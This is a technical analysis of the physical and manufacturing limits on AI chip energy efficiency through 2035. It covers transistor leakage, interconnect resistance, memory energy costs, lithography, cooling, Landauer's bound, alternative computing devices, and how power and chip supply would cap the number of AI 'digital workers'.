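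Tunnelling also causes leakage. An electron can cross a thin insulator without enough energy to overcome its energy barrier, and by a law of nature the chance of this increases exponentially as the insulator gets thinner. Thompson, Packan and Bohr warned in *MOS Scaling* that tunnelling would stop manufacturers from thinning the silicon dioxide under the gate. According to The Shape of Code, leakage becomes serious when the insulator is fewer than seven atoms thick.

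Manufacturers got around this limit from 2007 by switching from silicon dioxide to hafnium oxide. A hafnium oxide layer can be about five times as thick and still give the gate the same control over the channel. Manufacturers also had to redesign the gate, but the change worked, and the limit turned out to constrain silicon dioxide more than the industry as a whole.

Shortening the channel causes a different problem. With the source and drain closer together, the drain's voltage lowers the barrier by itself, and the gate loses control. Chipmakers counter this by putting the gate on more sides of the channel. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors leaking 10 nanoamps each would waste 520 W, nearly an H100's entire power. With the best FinFET figure they cite, the loss would be about 0.01 W.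 Fast processors probably leak much more than that, because their designers lower the threshold voltage to increase speed.

The 2 nm generation uses gate-all-around transistors, also called nanosheets. The channel consists of several thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and the gate surrounds each one. To make them, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the narrow gaps with insulator and metal. This adds difficult steps, but TSMC started mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and planned to ramp up five 2 nm fabs in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). TSMC says defects are falling faster than they did at 3 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). Samsung has made gate-all-around transistors since 2022,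 and Intel since 2025.

### What the 2 nm generation and its successors offer

Process names such as "3 nm" no longer refer to any physical length. In a 3 nm process, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart, and Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which this distance shrinks only to 38 nm by 2037. Transistors on the H100 are about 100 nm apart on average, with one for roughly every 10,000 square nanometres.

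TSMC names its next processes in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 suggests 1.4 nm. If the names were actual lengths, A14 would fit twice as many transistors into the same area as the 2 nm process, N2, but TSMC claims just over 20% more. Lengths would also shrink by 7% from A14 to A13, but TrendForce reports a reduction of about 3%.

The table lists what TSMC claims for its coming processes. The A16 figures are from Wccftech's *TSMC A16 node promises speed boost, power cut over 2nm*, and the N2U and A13 figures are from TSMC (2026). N2P is an improved version of N2. A chip can't have the full speed gain and the full power saving at the same time.

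| Process | Compared with | Speed gain | Power saving | Density gain | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | up to 10% | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 2–3% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 20% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | not stated | not stated | about 6% | 2029 |

These are a manufacturer's claims about its own products, and they cover only the logic circuits. If logic uses half of an AI chip's power, and memory and links use the other half, a 30% reduction in logic power reduces the total by 15%. Still, 30% is close to the reduction for a full generation in the fixed-voltage column of the earlier table, so progress has slowed since Dennard's time but has not stopped.

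### Wires that resist more as they narrow

An electron travels about 39 nm on average in copper before something deflects it, and about 6.7 nm in ruthenium, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). In a wire narrower than that distance, electrons keep hitting the sides, which adds resistance beyond what the smaller cross-section causes. Copper lines under 10 nm wide have about ten times the resistivity of bulk copper, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?*.

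Copper also spreads into the surrounding insulator unless a barrier layer stops it. The barrier must be at least 3 to 4 nm thick on each side, so a 10 nm line has room for only 2 to 4 nm of copper.

Ruthenium conducts better than copper in lines up to about 17 nm wide and is easier to etch, but it is difficult to electroplate and polish. The Belgian research centre imec has made ruthenium lines 8 nm wide, but only 40% of them met the resistance target, according to New Electronics' *Imec demonstrates 16nm pitch Ru lines with record-low resistance*. At slightly wider spacings, yields were 90% or more. Semiconductor Engineering expects manufacturers to switch from copper slowly, because they first exhaust what it can do.

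Wire resistance slows signals more than it increases energy use, because it does not appear in the energy formula C × V². Imec's wires averaged 656 ohms per micrometre. With the usual wire capacitance, a signal would take about half a nanosecond to travel 0.1 mm along one, almost a whole clock cycle of an H100. Designers therefore use the narrowest wires only for very short connections and send other signals through wider wires in higher layers. They also add amplifiers along the way, and these use energy.

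#### Power from the back of the wafer

Resistance wastes energy in the wires that supply power. A 700 W chip at 0.7 V draws 1,000 amps, so a resistance of only 0.05 milliohms would lower the voltage by 50 mV and waste 50 W. In most chips, this current passes through the same crowded wiring layers as the signals.

Backside power delivery puts the supply wires on the back of the wafer, where there is room to make them thick. TSMC will introduce it with A16, which it has delayed from late 2026 to 2027, followed by A12 in 2029. The manufacturer has to bond the finished front to a second wafer, grind away most of the original silicon, and line up new wiring with transistors it can no longer see directly. The thinner silicon also spreads heat less well, which makes hot spots worse. A TSMC executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* said that the wiring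 on the back must also shrink for the chip to benefit from further shrinking on the front.

### Moving data costs more than computing on it

A wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes when the wire gets narrower, because it also gets closer to neighbouring wires. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Transistors improved over that time, so a growing share of a chip's energy goes into wires.

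The table gives the energy for one 16-bit number. The on-chip figures are from Ho and colleagues. The HBM3e figure is from *RPU* (2026), a design study for a chip that runs reasoning models, and the DDR5 figure is from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026).

| Step | Energy | Compared with the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 pJ | 1× |
| Sending the number across a chip | 10 pJ | 64× |
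| Reading it from HBM3e, current high-bandwidth memory | 55 pJ | 370× |
| Reading it from ordinary DDR5 memory | 325 pJ | 2,200× |

Chips remain usable because they do many operations with each number they fetch. To write one token, the open model Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations, which use 0.027 joules at the GB200's rated efficiency. Fetching the active parameters for a single user would take 0.44 joules, 16 times as much. If 870 users share each pass, even fetching the entire 500-gigabyte model takes only 0.016 joules per token.

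Users can't share their caches, though. Reading the 4-gigabyte cache of a 128,000-token conversation takes 0.11 joules for every token generated. For agents with long histories, reading memory can therefore use several times more energy than arithmetic on the parameters, and better transistors in the processor would do little to reduce that energy.

#### Shorter paths

The obvious remedy is to shorten the wires. *RPU* proposes smaller memory stacks that use 1.45 pJ per bit, compared with 3.44 for HBM3e, but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* considers doing the arithmetic inside the memory chip. Its figures for HBM, the memory used with AI chips, imply that this would reduce energy use by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.7. The paper also estimates a larger reduction, from 3,010 pJ to 170 pJ per step, but that is relative to a conventional server,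 which uses a different kind of memory.

*The xPU-athalon* (2026) makes a far larger claim for Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, that sending data 161 mm across the wafer took 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s. That ratio can't be true of a busy link. At 0.7 V, a wire that long needs about 16 pJ per bit, so the H100 would need half a microjoule per bit and would draw about 2 megawatts at its full 450 gigabytes a second. The test probably sent small amounts of data and counted power the H100s use even when they aren't sending data. The paper's figure of 2.7 times less energy than chips from Groq, another maker of AI hardware, is more believable.

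#### Optical links

Light can replace electricity for carrying signals between packages and racks. Fast electrical signals fade within a metre or two of copper, and circuits at both ends use power to restore them. Light loses almost nothing in a fibre over that distance, but the chip has to convert the signal to light and back.

In most data centres, a plug-in module at the edge of the circuit board converts electrical signals to light, so the signal must first cross the board as electricity. Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the chip's package. TSMC says its version, due to start production in 2026, is twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module and cuts the delay tenfold. However, a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole package, whereas a technician can replace a faulty module in a minute. In SEMI's *The Race to A Trillion*, Intel's manufacturing technology chief,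 Naga Chandrasekaran, calls co-packaged optics essential for AI. That seems right for links between racks, but the conversion uses too much energy for light to replace the short wires inside a processor.

### Memory cells that have nearly stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need most often in static random-access memory (SRAM), next to the arithmetic units. Reading a byte from SRAM takes roughly a hundredth of the energy of reading one from main memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). More SRAM would therefore save a lot of energy, but it is taking up more of the chip relative to logic.

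TSMC's smallest SRAM cell covered 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. It was still 0.021 in N3E, the main 3 nm process, though logic became about 1.6 times as dense. If SRAM and logic each took up half of a 5 nm chip, moving the design to N3E would reduce its area by 19%. If SRAM had shrunk as much as logic, the reduction would be 38%.

A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two circuits that keep each other stable, one at high voltage and the other at low. The two sides have to match, but tiny transistors differ at random because a few atoms more or less change the voltage at which they switch on. If the mismatch is too large, the cell loses its contents. Dennard and colleagues found in 2006 that these variations made SRAM unreliable at low voltage, and that shrinking the transistors made the problem worse. Designers therefore can't lower the voltage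 of the rest of the chip unless they give the memory a separate supply.

Nanosheets help a little because their threshold voltages vary less. The other approach is to make the memory as a separate die, in an older and cheaper process, and stack it on or under the processor. This saves expensive wafer area but adds a bonding step and makes the processor harder to cool. The limit on SRAM therefore comes from today's cell design and from cost, and a smaller way to store a bit is physically possible.

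### Printing limits

The H100's die covers 814 mm², close to the reticle limit of 858 mm², so a single die can't get much larger. Joining several dies in one package avoids this limit but sends more data over longer, more costly connections.

The wavelength of light limits how small a detail can be printed on a chip. In a repeating pattern, the narrowest lines that one exposure can print are a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With the standard aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nm, and factories reach around 13 nm in practice. High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55, which lowers the theoretical limit to 6 nm.

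This physical limit applies only to a single exposure. A factory can print finer patterns by exposing the wafer two or more times with shifted masks, but each exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others. High-NA machines avoid some of these extra exposures, but they cost nearly twice as much and expose only half the usual area at once. A die as large as the H100's would need either two exposures joined at a seam or a design split into two smaller dies.

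Random errors are harder to avoid. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from the previous generation of machines, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. If the light-sensitive layer absorbs a fifth of a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a spot 15 nm across absorbs about 900 photons, with a typical random variation of 3%. A spot 8 nm across absorbs about 260, with a variation of 6%.

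A chip has tens of billions of such spots, so even with a variation of six per cent, a few dozen of them would get over a third less light than intended, enough to leave a hole closed or a line broken. Halving the variation takes four times the dose, so each machine exposes far fewer wafers an hour. Factories can keep improving reliability by raising the dose for a long time, and the practical limit is what customers will pay per wafer.

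### Heat and stacking

An H100 package gives off up to 700 W, and its processor covers 8.1 cm². If all the heat came from the processor, that would be 86 W per square centimetre, more than ten times the figure for a kitchen hotplate. The silicon has to stay below about 100 °C, so coolant at 40 °C leaves a temperature difference of about 60 degrees to drive the heat out. At the same temperatures, doubling the power per area would require halving the thermal resistance between the silicon and the coolant.

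Liquid cooling is the main response to chip heat. Carrying away 1 kW takes about 1.4 litres of water a minute, or 5,000 litres of air, if the coolant warms by 10°C. Most new AI racks already pump liquid through metal plates on top of the chips. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues pointed to a more advanced method, in which liquid runs through tiny grooves cut into the back of the chip. This removes a layer of material between the silicon and the coolant, but the grooves can clog, a leak can destroy the chip, and pumping takes energy.

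Heat is the main reason designers can't simply stack processors to get around the limit on die area. Two stacked processors give off twice the heat through the same surface, and heat from the lower one has to pass through the upper one. With the same cooling, each would have to run at half power. Stacking saves some energy by shortening wires, but it can't double a chip's computing power unless each operation takes about half the energy. Memory is easier to stack because it gives off less heat, though it also tolerates less. Above about 85 °C, the cells in high-bandwidth memory lose their charge faster and need refreshing more often.

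TSMC plans to stack A14 dies on one another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per area as in stacks of 2 nm dies. The industry also wants to stack individual transistors. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor side by side, and placing one type on top of the other could shrink the area of a basic circuit by up to about half. The factory would have to build the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, and then connect the two. The processes TSMC has announced up to 2029 all use ordinary nanosheets, so stacked transistors will probably reach its customers in the 2030s. Stacking would put more transistors under each square centimetre of cooling but would not lower the supply voltage, so when power is scarce it would help mainly by shortening the wires.

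## How much more computing can each watt yield by 2035?

AI chips sold in 2035 could do 2.5 to 20 times as many operations per joule as those of late 2026, with a middle estimate of about 6 times. Conventional circuits could improve by much more than that before they reach physical limits. But progress will probably slow, because most of the gains since 2016 came from circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic and from numbers with fewer bits, and designers can't repeat either change many times.

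### The measured trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. The most efficient chip at the time was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. In late 2026 Epoch AI still put the rate at roughly 40% a year. Its hardware database (described in *Machine learning hardware*) takes performance from manufacturers' datasheets, so the trend is in rated efficiency, not efficiency in use.

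Most other measures show slower growth. In 2023 Epoch AI found that the computing per watt of AI chips doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. For leading AI supercomputers, it has grown 34% a year. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in each of 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so each watt yielded about a third more computing every year.

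The newest chips also improved by less than 40% a year. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that 8-bit operations per watt rose 47% from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The combined gain is 2.7-fold in about four years, or 28% a year. These figures are consistent with the chips' rated speeds if a Rubin draws 2.3 kW, the higher of the two power settings that AgentWiki lists.

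Gains for whole sites are harder to estimate. NVIDIA describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which allows 2.5 kW for each chip and its share of the site's other electricity use, or 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt. If the chips use 40% of a site's electricity, as Epoch AI estimates for today's AI data centres, each Rubin needs 4.5 to 5.8 kW in total, and a gigawatt can run 1.5 to 2 million H100e. The lower estimate is more believable, and it fits Meta's plans for Hyperion.

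### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, the P100, did 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, at a rated power of 300 W. A Rubin does 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 2.3 kW. That is a 240-fold gain in operations per joule in ten years, but a 4-bit operation is much simpler than a 16-bit one. The table splits the gain into its parts.

| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2026 | Factor |
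|---|---|
| Tensor cores (P100 to V100) | 6.3× |
| Better transistors (12 nm to 3 nm) | about 2.9× |
| Other improvements at 16 bits | about 1.5× |
| From 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 4.4× |
| From 8-bit to 4-bit numbers | 2× |
| Total | 240× |

Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction. An ordinary processor uses most of its energy to fetch instructions and move numbers, and a tensor core spreads that energy over many multiplications. Nvidia introduced them in the V100 in 2017, and 16-bit operations per joule rose more than sixfold in one year. Better tensor cores can still save energy, but the gain from introducing them cannot be repeated.

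The transistor figure is an estimate that assumes a 30% power saving in each of the three full process generations between the V100 and Rubin, which gives a factor of 2.9. The remaining factor of 1.5 covers everything else that designers did for 16-bit arithmetic. Together, transistors and design raised 16-bit efficiency by only about 17% a year after 2017. This is close to another Epoch AI figure, which puts growth in raw chip speed at around 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

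The split between design and precision is partly arbitrary, because Nvidia chose to give Rubin little 16-bit hardware. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 4 and 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. The 3.5-fold speed-up comes from 40% more processing units, tensor cores twice as wide, and a 25% faster clock. But power per chip has almost doubled, so only about half of that speed-up is a gain in efficiency. At 16 bits, a Rubin running at full power does slightly fewer operations per joule than Meta's MTIA did in 2024.

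#### Tokens per megawatt

Nvidia and its customers report much bigger gains in tokens per watt than in arithmetic per watt. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, found that Vera Rubin racks produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 racks when running the same model at the same speed per user. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a gain of up to 30 times over the GB300 for coding agents.

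Some of this gain is real, because Rubin has about 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, and bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text. But the largest ratios occur at speeds that the older racks can barely reach. CoreWeave's chart also plots output per chip, with a gap that peaks near 10. If the 10 is a ratio per chip, the gain per megawatt would be nearer 5, since each Rubin draws almost twice as much power as a GB200. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the 30-fold result.

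In the capacity identity, these gains raise utilisation but don't change operations per joule. They could considerably increase the number of digital workers, but they can't continue for as long as gains in operations per joule, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

### Why shorter numbers run out

A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit whole numbers by the longhand method needs 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit products. It needs 64 for 8-bit numbers and 16 for 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits can therefore save up to three-quarters of the multiplier's energy. In practice chips gain less, often a factor of two, because the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its number of bits, and the circuits that add up the products must keep more bits than the numbers being multiplied.

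AI models can use short numbers because their output combines the effects of many parameters, and small rounding errors in each tend to cancel out. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, the positive ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks this range, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

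The length of the numbers can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each halving doubled the operations per joule, the total gain would be fourfold. The useful gain would be smaller because coarser rounding makes a model less accurate. For example, if a 2-bit model needed 50% more parameters to match a 4-bit one, doubling the operations per joule would raise output per joule by only a third. Researchers have trained language models whose parameters take only the values −1, 0 and 1, but those models still use longer numbers for the data that passes between layers.

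Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for inference but 35 quadrillion for training. The higher figure seems to rely on what Nvidia calls adaptive compression, so 35 quadrillion is the safer estimate of how many operations the circuits perform.

Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to be widely adopted in past cycles. Blackwell was Nvidia's first generation to support 4-bit floating-point formats such as NVFP4, so most AI work may not use them until about 2028. Although the hardware already exists, moving from 8 to 4 bits can still as much as double the work done per joule.

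### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. A simple model of a bit is a box with a partition down the middle and a single gas molecule inside, in the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half, whichever side it started on. One way is to remove the partition, let the molecule move throughout the box, and push it into the left half with a piston.

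A single molecule exerts a pressure of kT ÷ V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume. The work needed to squeeze it slowly from the full volume into half is the sum of pressure times change in volume:

work = ∫ (kT ÷ V) dV, from V/2 to V = kT × ln 2

The temperature hasn't changed, so the molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, and all the work leaves the box as heat. The second law of thermodynamics sets the same bound for any device, because erasing a bit reduces two equally likely states to one. At 300 K the bound is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

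A Rubin GPU uses about 6.6 × 10^-14 joules for each 4-bit operation, 23 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Even if each operation required 30 erasures, the GPU would use 760,000 times the minimum. Conventional circuits can't close most of this gap.

Part of the reason is that heat makes electrons move at random. This motion flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that protects the bit. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability is one-half, so the bit stores nothing. A Rubin has 336 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch two billion times a second, the chip makes about 2 × 10^27 switches a year. Keeping errors below one a year then requires a barrier of about 63 kT, which is 90 times Landauer's bound.

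Wires add far more. Charging 100 nanometres of wire to today's 0.7 V takes about 10^-17 joules, or 3,400 times the bound. Leakage keeps designers from lowering that voltage much. The circuits that fetch, schedule and route the numbers also have to switch.

### An estimate of the practical limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become with these costs included. They considered three sources of loss: switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They found that leakage could be negligible in modern transistors and left it out, so their model has two terms:

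energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × V²

The estimate starts from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. The maximum is 3,000, which allows for control circuits and other overhead. Each switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. Each switch also charges a wire 12.5 to 190 nanometres long to between 0.1 and 0.6 V. The wire's capacitance per unit length ranges from a tenth of today's value to today's value.

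Ho and colleagues draw values at random from these ranges, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and compute the efficiency for each draw. The central result is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Given the uncertainty, they put the possible further improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

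The paper has two errors that hardly matter. It gives Landauer's bound as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. It also does not square the voltage in its printed range for wire losses. Squaring it gives a central estimate of roughly 5 to 7 × 10^15, so the simulation itself probably used the right formula.

The omission of main memory is more serious. The model covers an arithmetic unit and its short wires, but an AI chip also spends energy reading parameters and caches from HBM. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the efficiency of arithmetic alone, and a chip running long agent sessions would stay well below it.

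#### The remaining factor for a 2026 chip

The table applies the same scaling to Rubin, with energy proportional to the square of the number of bits.

| Number format | Estimated limit (operations per joule) | H100 | Limit ÷ H100 | Rubin | Limit ÷ Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 169 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 415 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 154 |
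| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | none | none | 1.5 × 10^13 | 309 |

The remaining factor for Rubin is between 154 and 309. It is largest at 4 bits because the chip does only twice as many operations there as at 8 bits, while the model allows four times as many.

If 8-bit efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, it will reach the central estimate of the physical limit in 15 years, around 2041. At the recent rate of 28% a year, it will get there in about 2047. If the true limit is five times lower, the dates become 2036 and 2040. On these figures, the physical limit for conventional arithmetic is unlikely to stop progress before 2035.

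#### What roadmaps expect

Chips built by 2035 may fall far short of what is possible in principle. The central estimate assumes a voltage of about 0.25 V and wires of about 50 nanometres. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Ho and colleagues cite, projected 0.6 V and a gate spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, with no fall in capacitance per unit length. Moving from 0.7 V and 48 nanometres to these values would cut the energy per wire by only 42%, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain in more than a decade.

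Designers could do more by switching fewer wires for each operation. At today's voltage and typical wire lengths, Rubin's energy use is equivalent to charging about 2,800 wires for each 4-bit operation, almost the top of the model's range. Part of that energy goes to memory and links between chips. If designers cut the figure to 300 wires and factories followed the 2022 roadmap, efficiency would rise 16-fold. Design would contribute a factor of nine, the larger part of that gain.

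Some official targets are much more optimistic than that roadmap. AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as efficient between 2024 and 2030, which requires gains of 65% a year. Those gains can come from better memory, networks and number formats, so the target is weak evidence of how fast transistors will improve. A US Department of Energy programme aims to double efficiency every two years for two decades. Neither AMD nor the programme faces a penalty for missing its target.

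### Devices outside the limit

Ho and colleagues' estimate applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from the processor, and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. Several technologies lack at least one of these features.

#### Computing inside memory

An analogue memory chip can store a model's parameters as electrical conductances in a grid of cells. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs. Each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column, so the grid multiplies the inputs by a whole matrix without moving the parameters. The converters that turn the currents back into digital numbers use much of the energy saved, and noise limits precision.

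In 2025 the American start-up EnCharge AI announced a related laptop chip that adds charges instead of currents. The company rates it at over 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 8.25 W, or about 24 trillion per joule. That is three times Rubin's figure, but Rubin's power also runs fast memory and links for models far too large for a laptop.

Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany reported in 2025 that analogue memory circuits could run a language model's attention step, which reads the cache, with up to 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. That figure comes from a simulation of the full system and covers only attention, which is part of a model's work. Volume production by 2035 is plausible for small devices and already close for some. It is much less certain for data centres, where models have up to trillions of parameters and change every few months.

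#### Optical processors

Light can multiply numbers as it passes through a material whose transparency represents a parameter. The multiplication takes almost no energy, but the lasers, detectors and converters need power. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published measurements of a processor that ran several standard AI models. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second at close to 16-bit precision, using 78 W of electricity and 1.6 W of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, fewer than an H100 does.

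The same year, Microsoft researchers projected that an optical computer could do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about 65 times Rubin's figure. Their prototype handled only a few hundred parameters at a time. Optical links are already entering production, but optical arithmetic would have to improve enormously to supply a noticeable share of AI computing by 2035.

#### Superconducting logic

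Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. A superconducting switch uses about 2 × 10^-19 joules per operation, but it must operate at around 4 K. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred. If cooling takes 500 joules per joule of heat, each operation uses about 10^-16 joules in total, which is the low end of the 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules that Ho and colleagues give for ordinary logic gates. Superconducting wires would save more, since they carry signals with very little loss.

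Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, said in 2025 that its superconducting design could achieve 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after counting the power used for cooling. This was a target, and the company planned to have only a first, basic chip by the end of 2026. Superconducting memory takes up far more space per bit than ordinary memory. A few pilot systems are possible by 2035, but large-scale production is unlikely.

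#### Reversible logic

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so in principle it can recover nearly all its energy. To do this, it raises and lowers voltages slowly and returns the charge to the supply. Doubling the time each step takes halves the energy lost, but the same output then requires twice as many circuits.

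Vaire Computing, a British start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered less than half of the energy used in simple circuits. The chip was made with an ordinary manufacturing process, which is an advantage over the other technologies, but it didn't run an AI model. Reversible logic also needs more silicon, which makes it unattractive while wafers are scarce. It is more likely to matter after 2035, when conventional chips may be nearing their limit.

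### Slow, middle and fast gains to 2035

The cases below compare chips sold in 2035 with a Rubin running 8-bit arithmetic in late 2026. They assume conventional digital chips, since none of the alternatives seems likely to supply a large share of AI computing by then. Switching to numbers with fewer bits counts as a gain only to the extent that it increases useful output.

| Source of the gain | Slow | Middle | Fast |
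|---|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | 1.7× | 2.5× | 4.2× |
| Better design, wiring and memory | 1.5× | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Shorter numbers | 1× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Total, 2026 to 2035 | 2.5× | 6× | 20× |
| Growth per year | 11% | 22% | 40% |

In the slow case, transistors improve only as much as the 2022 roadmap expected, design improves as it did at 16 bits between the V100 and Rubin, and rounding errors cancel the benefit of 4-bit numbers. This is slower than any of the published trends, but not much slower than the trend of 17% a year at a fixed number of bits.

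The middle case assumes four more process generations, each cutting the energy per operation by 20% across the whole chip. Manufacturers claim up to 30% for logic, but memory and links will probably improve less. It also assumes that most inference moves to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy that developers have to make up for. Computing per watt grows 22% a year, below the recent 28%, because Nvidia can't keep shifting silicon from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

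In the fast case, the full 30% applies to the whole chip in each of the four generations, designers cut overhead by more than half, and 4-bit numbers work as well as 8-bit ones. This would continue Epoch AI's 40% trend until 2035. It needs no new physics, but nearly everything would have to go well for nine years, so the middle case is more likely.

If the average chip in use in 2035 is two years old, the middle case puts average computing per watt about a third below that of new chips. The gap was wider in late 2025, when chips in use averaged 670,000 H100e per gigawatt, while sites with Rubin chips should reach 1.5 to 2 million. Replacing old chips with ones already on sale would therefore more than double the computing that each gigawatt supports.

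## Which limit binds first, and how many digital workers would each allow?

If chip supply, power and efficiency all follow their middle cases, electricity is the tightest limit from about 2027. It would allow about 3 billion digital workers in 2030 and 16 billion in 2035 if each worker still needs as much computing as today. Chips could be the tighter limit if memory production grows slowly. The computing needed per worker is much less certain than any of the hardware figures, and it could change both worker estimates by a large factor.

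### Earlier comparisons of the limits

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
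| Latency (the minimum time to process each batch of data) | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible, and that power would probably bind first and chips second. But it thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and has added 100 GW before.

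Only power and chips matter much for digital workers. A finished model needs no new training data to run, and requests from different users don't have to wait for each other. The size of the gap between the power and chip limits on training doesn't apply to digital workers, because a training run can use only one company's share of the power and chips. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have a third of US AI power and put 80% of it into a single run.

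Its power estimate has turned out far too low. It expected US data centres to reach 90 GW by 2030 and subtracted 60 GW for other uses, leaving 30 GW for AI. About 50 GW of AI data centres are already operating worldwide at the end of 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, which would put US AI power at about 36 GW. The country has probably passed the 30 GW expected for 2030 four years early.

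The chip estimate has been more accurate. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and the number of CoWoS wafers has since roughly doubled each year, which is the top of that range. Epoch AI's median estimate for one company's largest training run was 100 million H100e. If that company had a quarter of the world's chips and used 80% of them for the run, the world would have 500 million H100e, a little below the slow case for 2030.

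In April 2025, AI 2027 projected that AI chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per chip 1.35-fold, giving a world total of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

| End of year | H100e, AI 2027 | H100e, later estimate | Power, AI 2027 | Power, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million | 29 GW | 65 GW |
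| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million, on the recent trend | 62 GW | |

The later power figures cover all chips sold, including those not yet running. AI 2027's chip estimate was slightly low, but its power estimate was only about half the later figure because it assumed that an H100e would need 750 watts in 2025. Later estimates imply about 1,500 watts.

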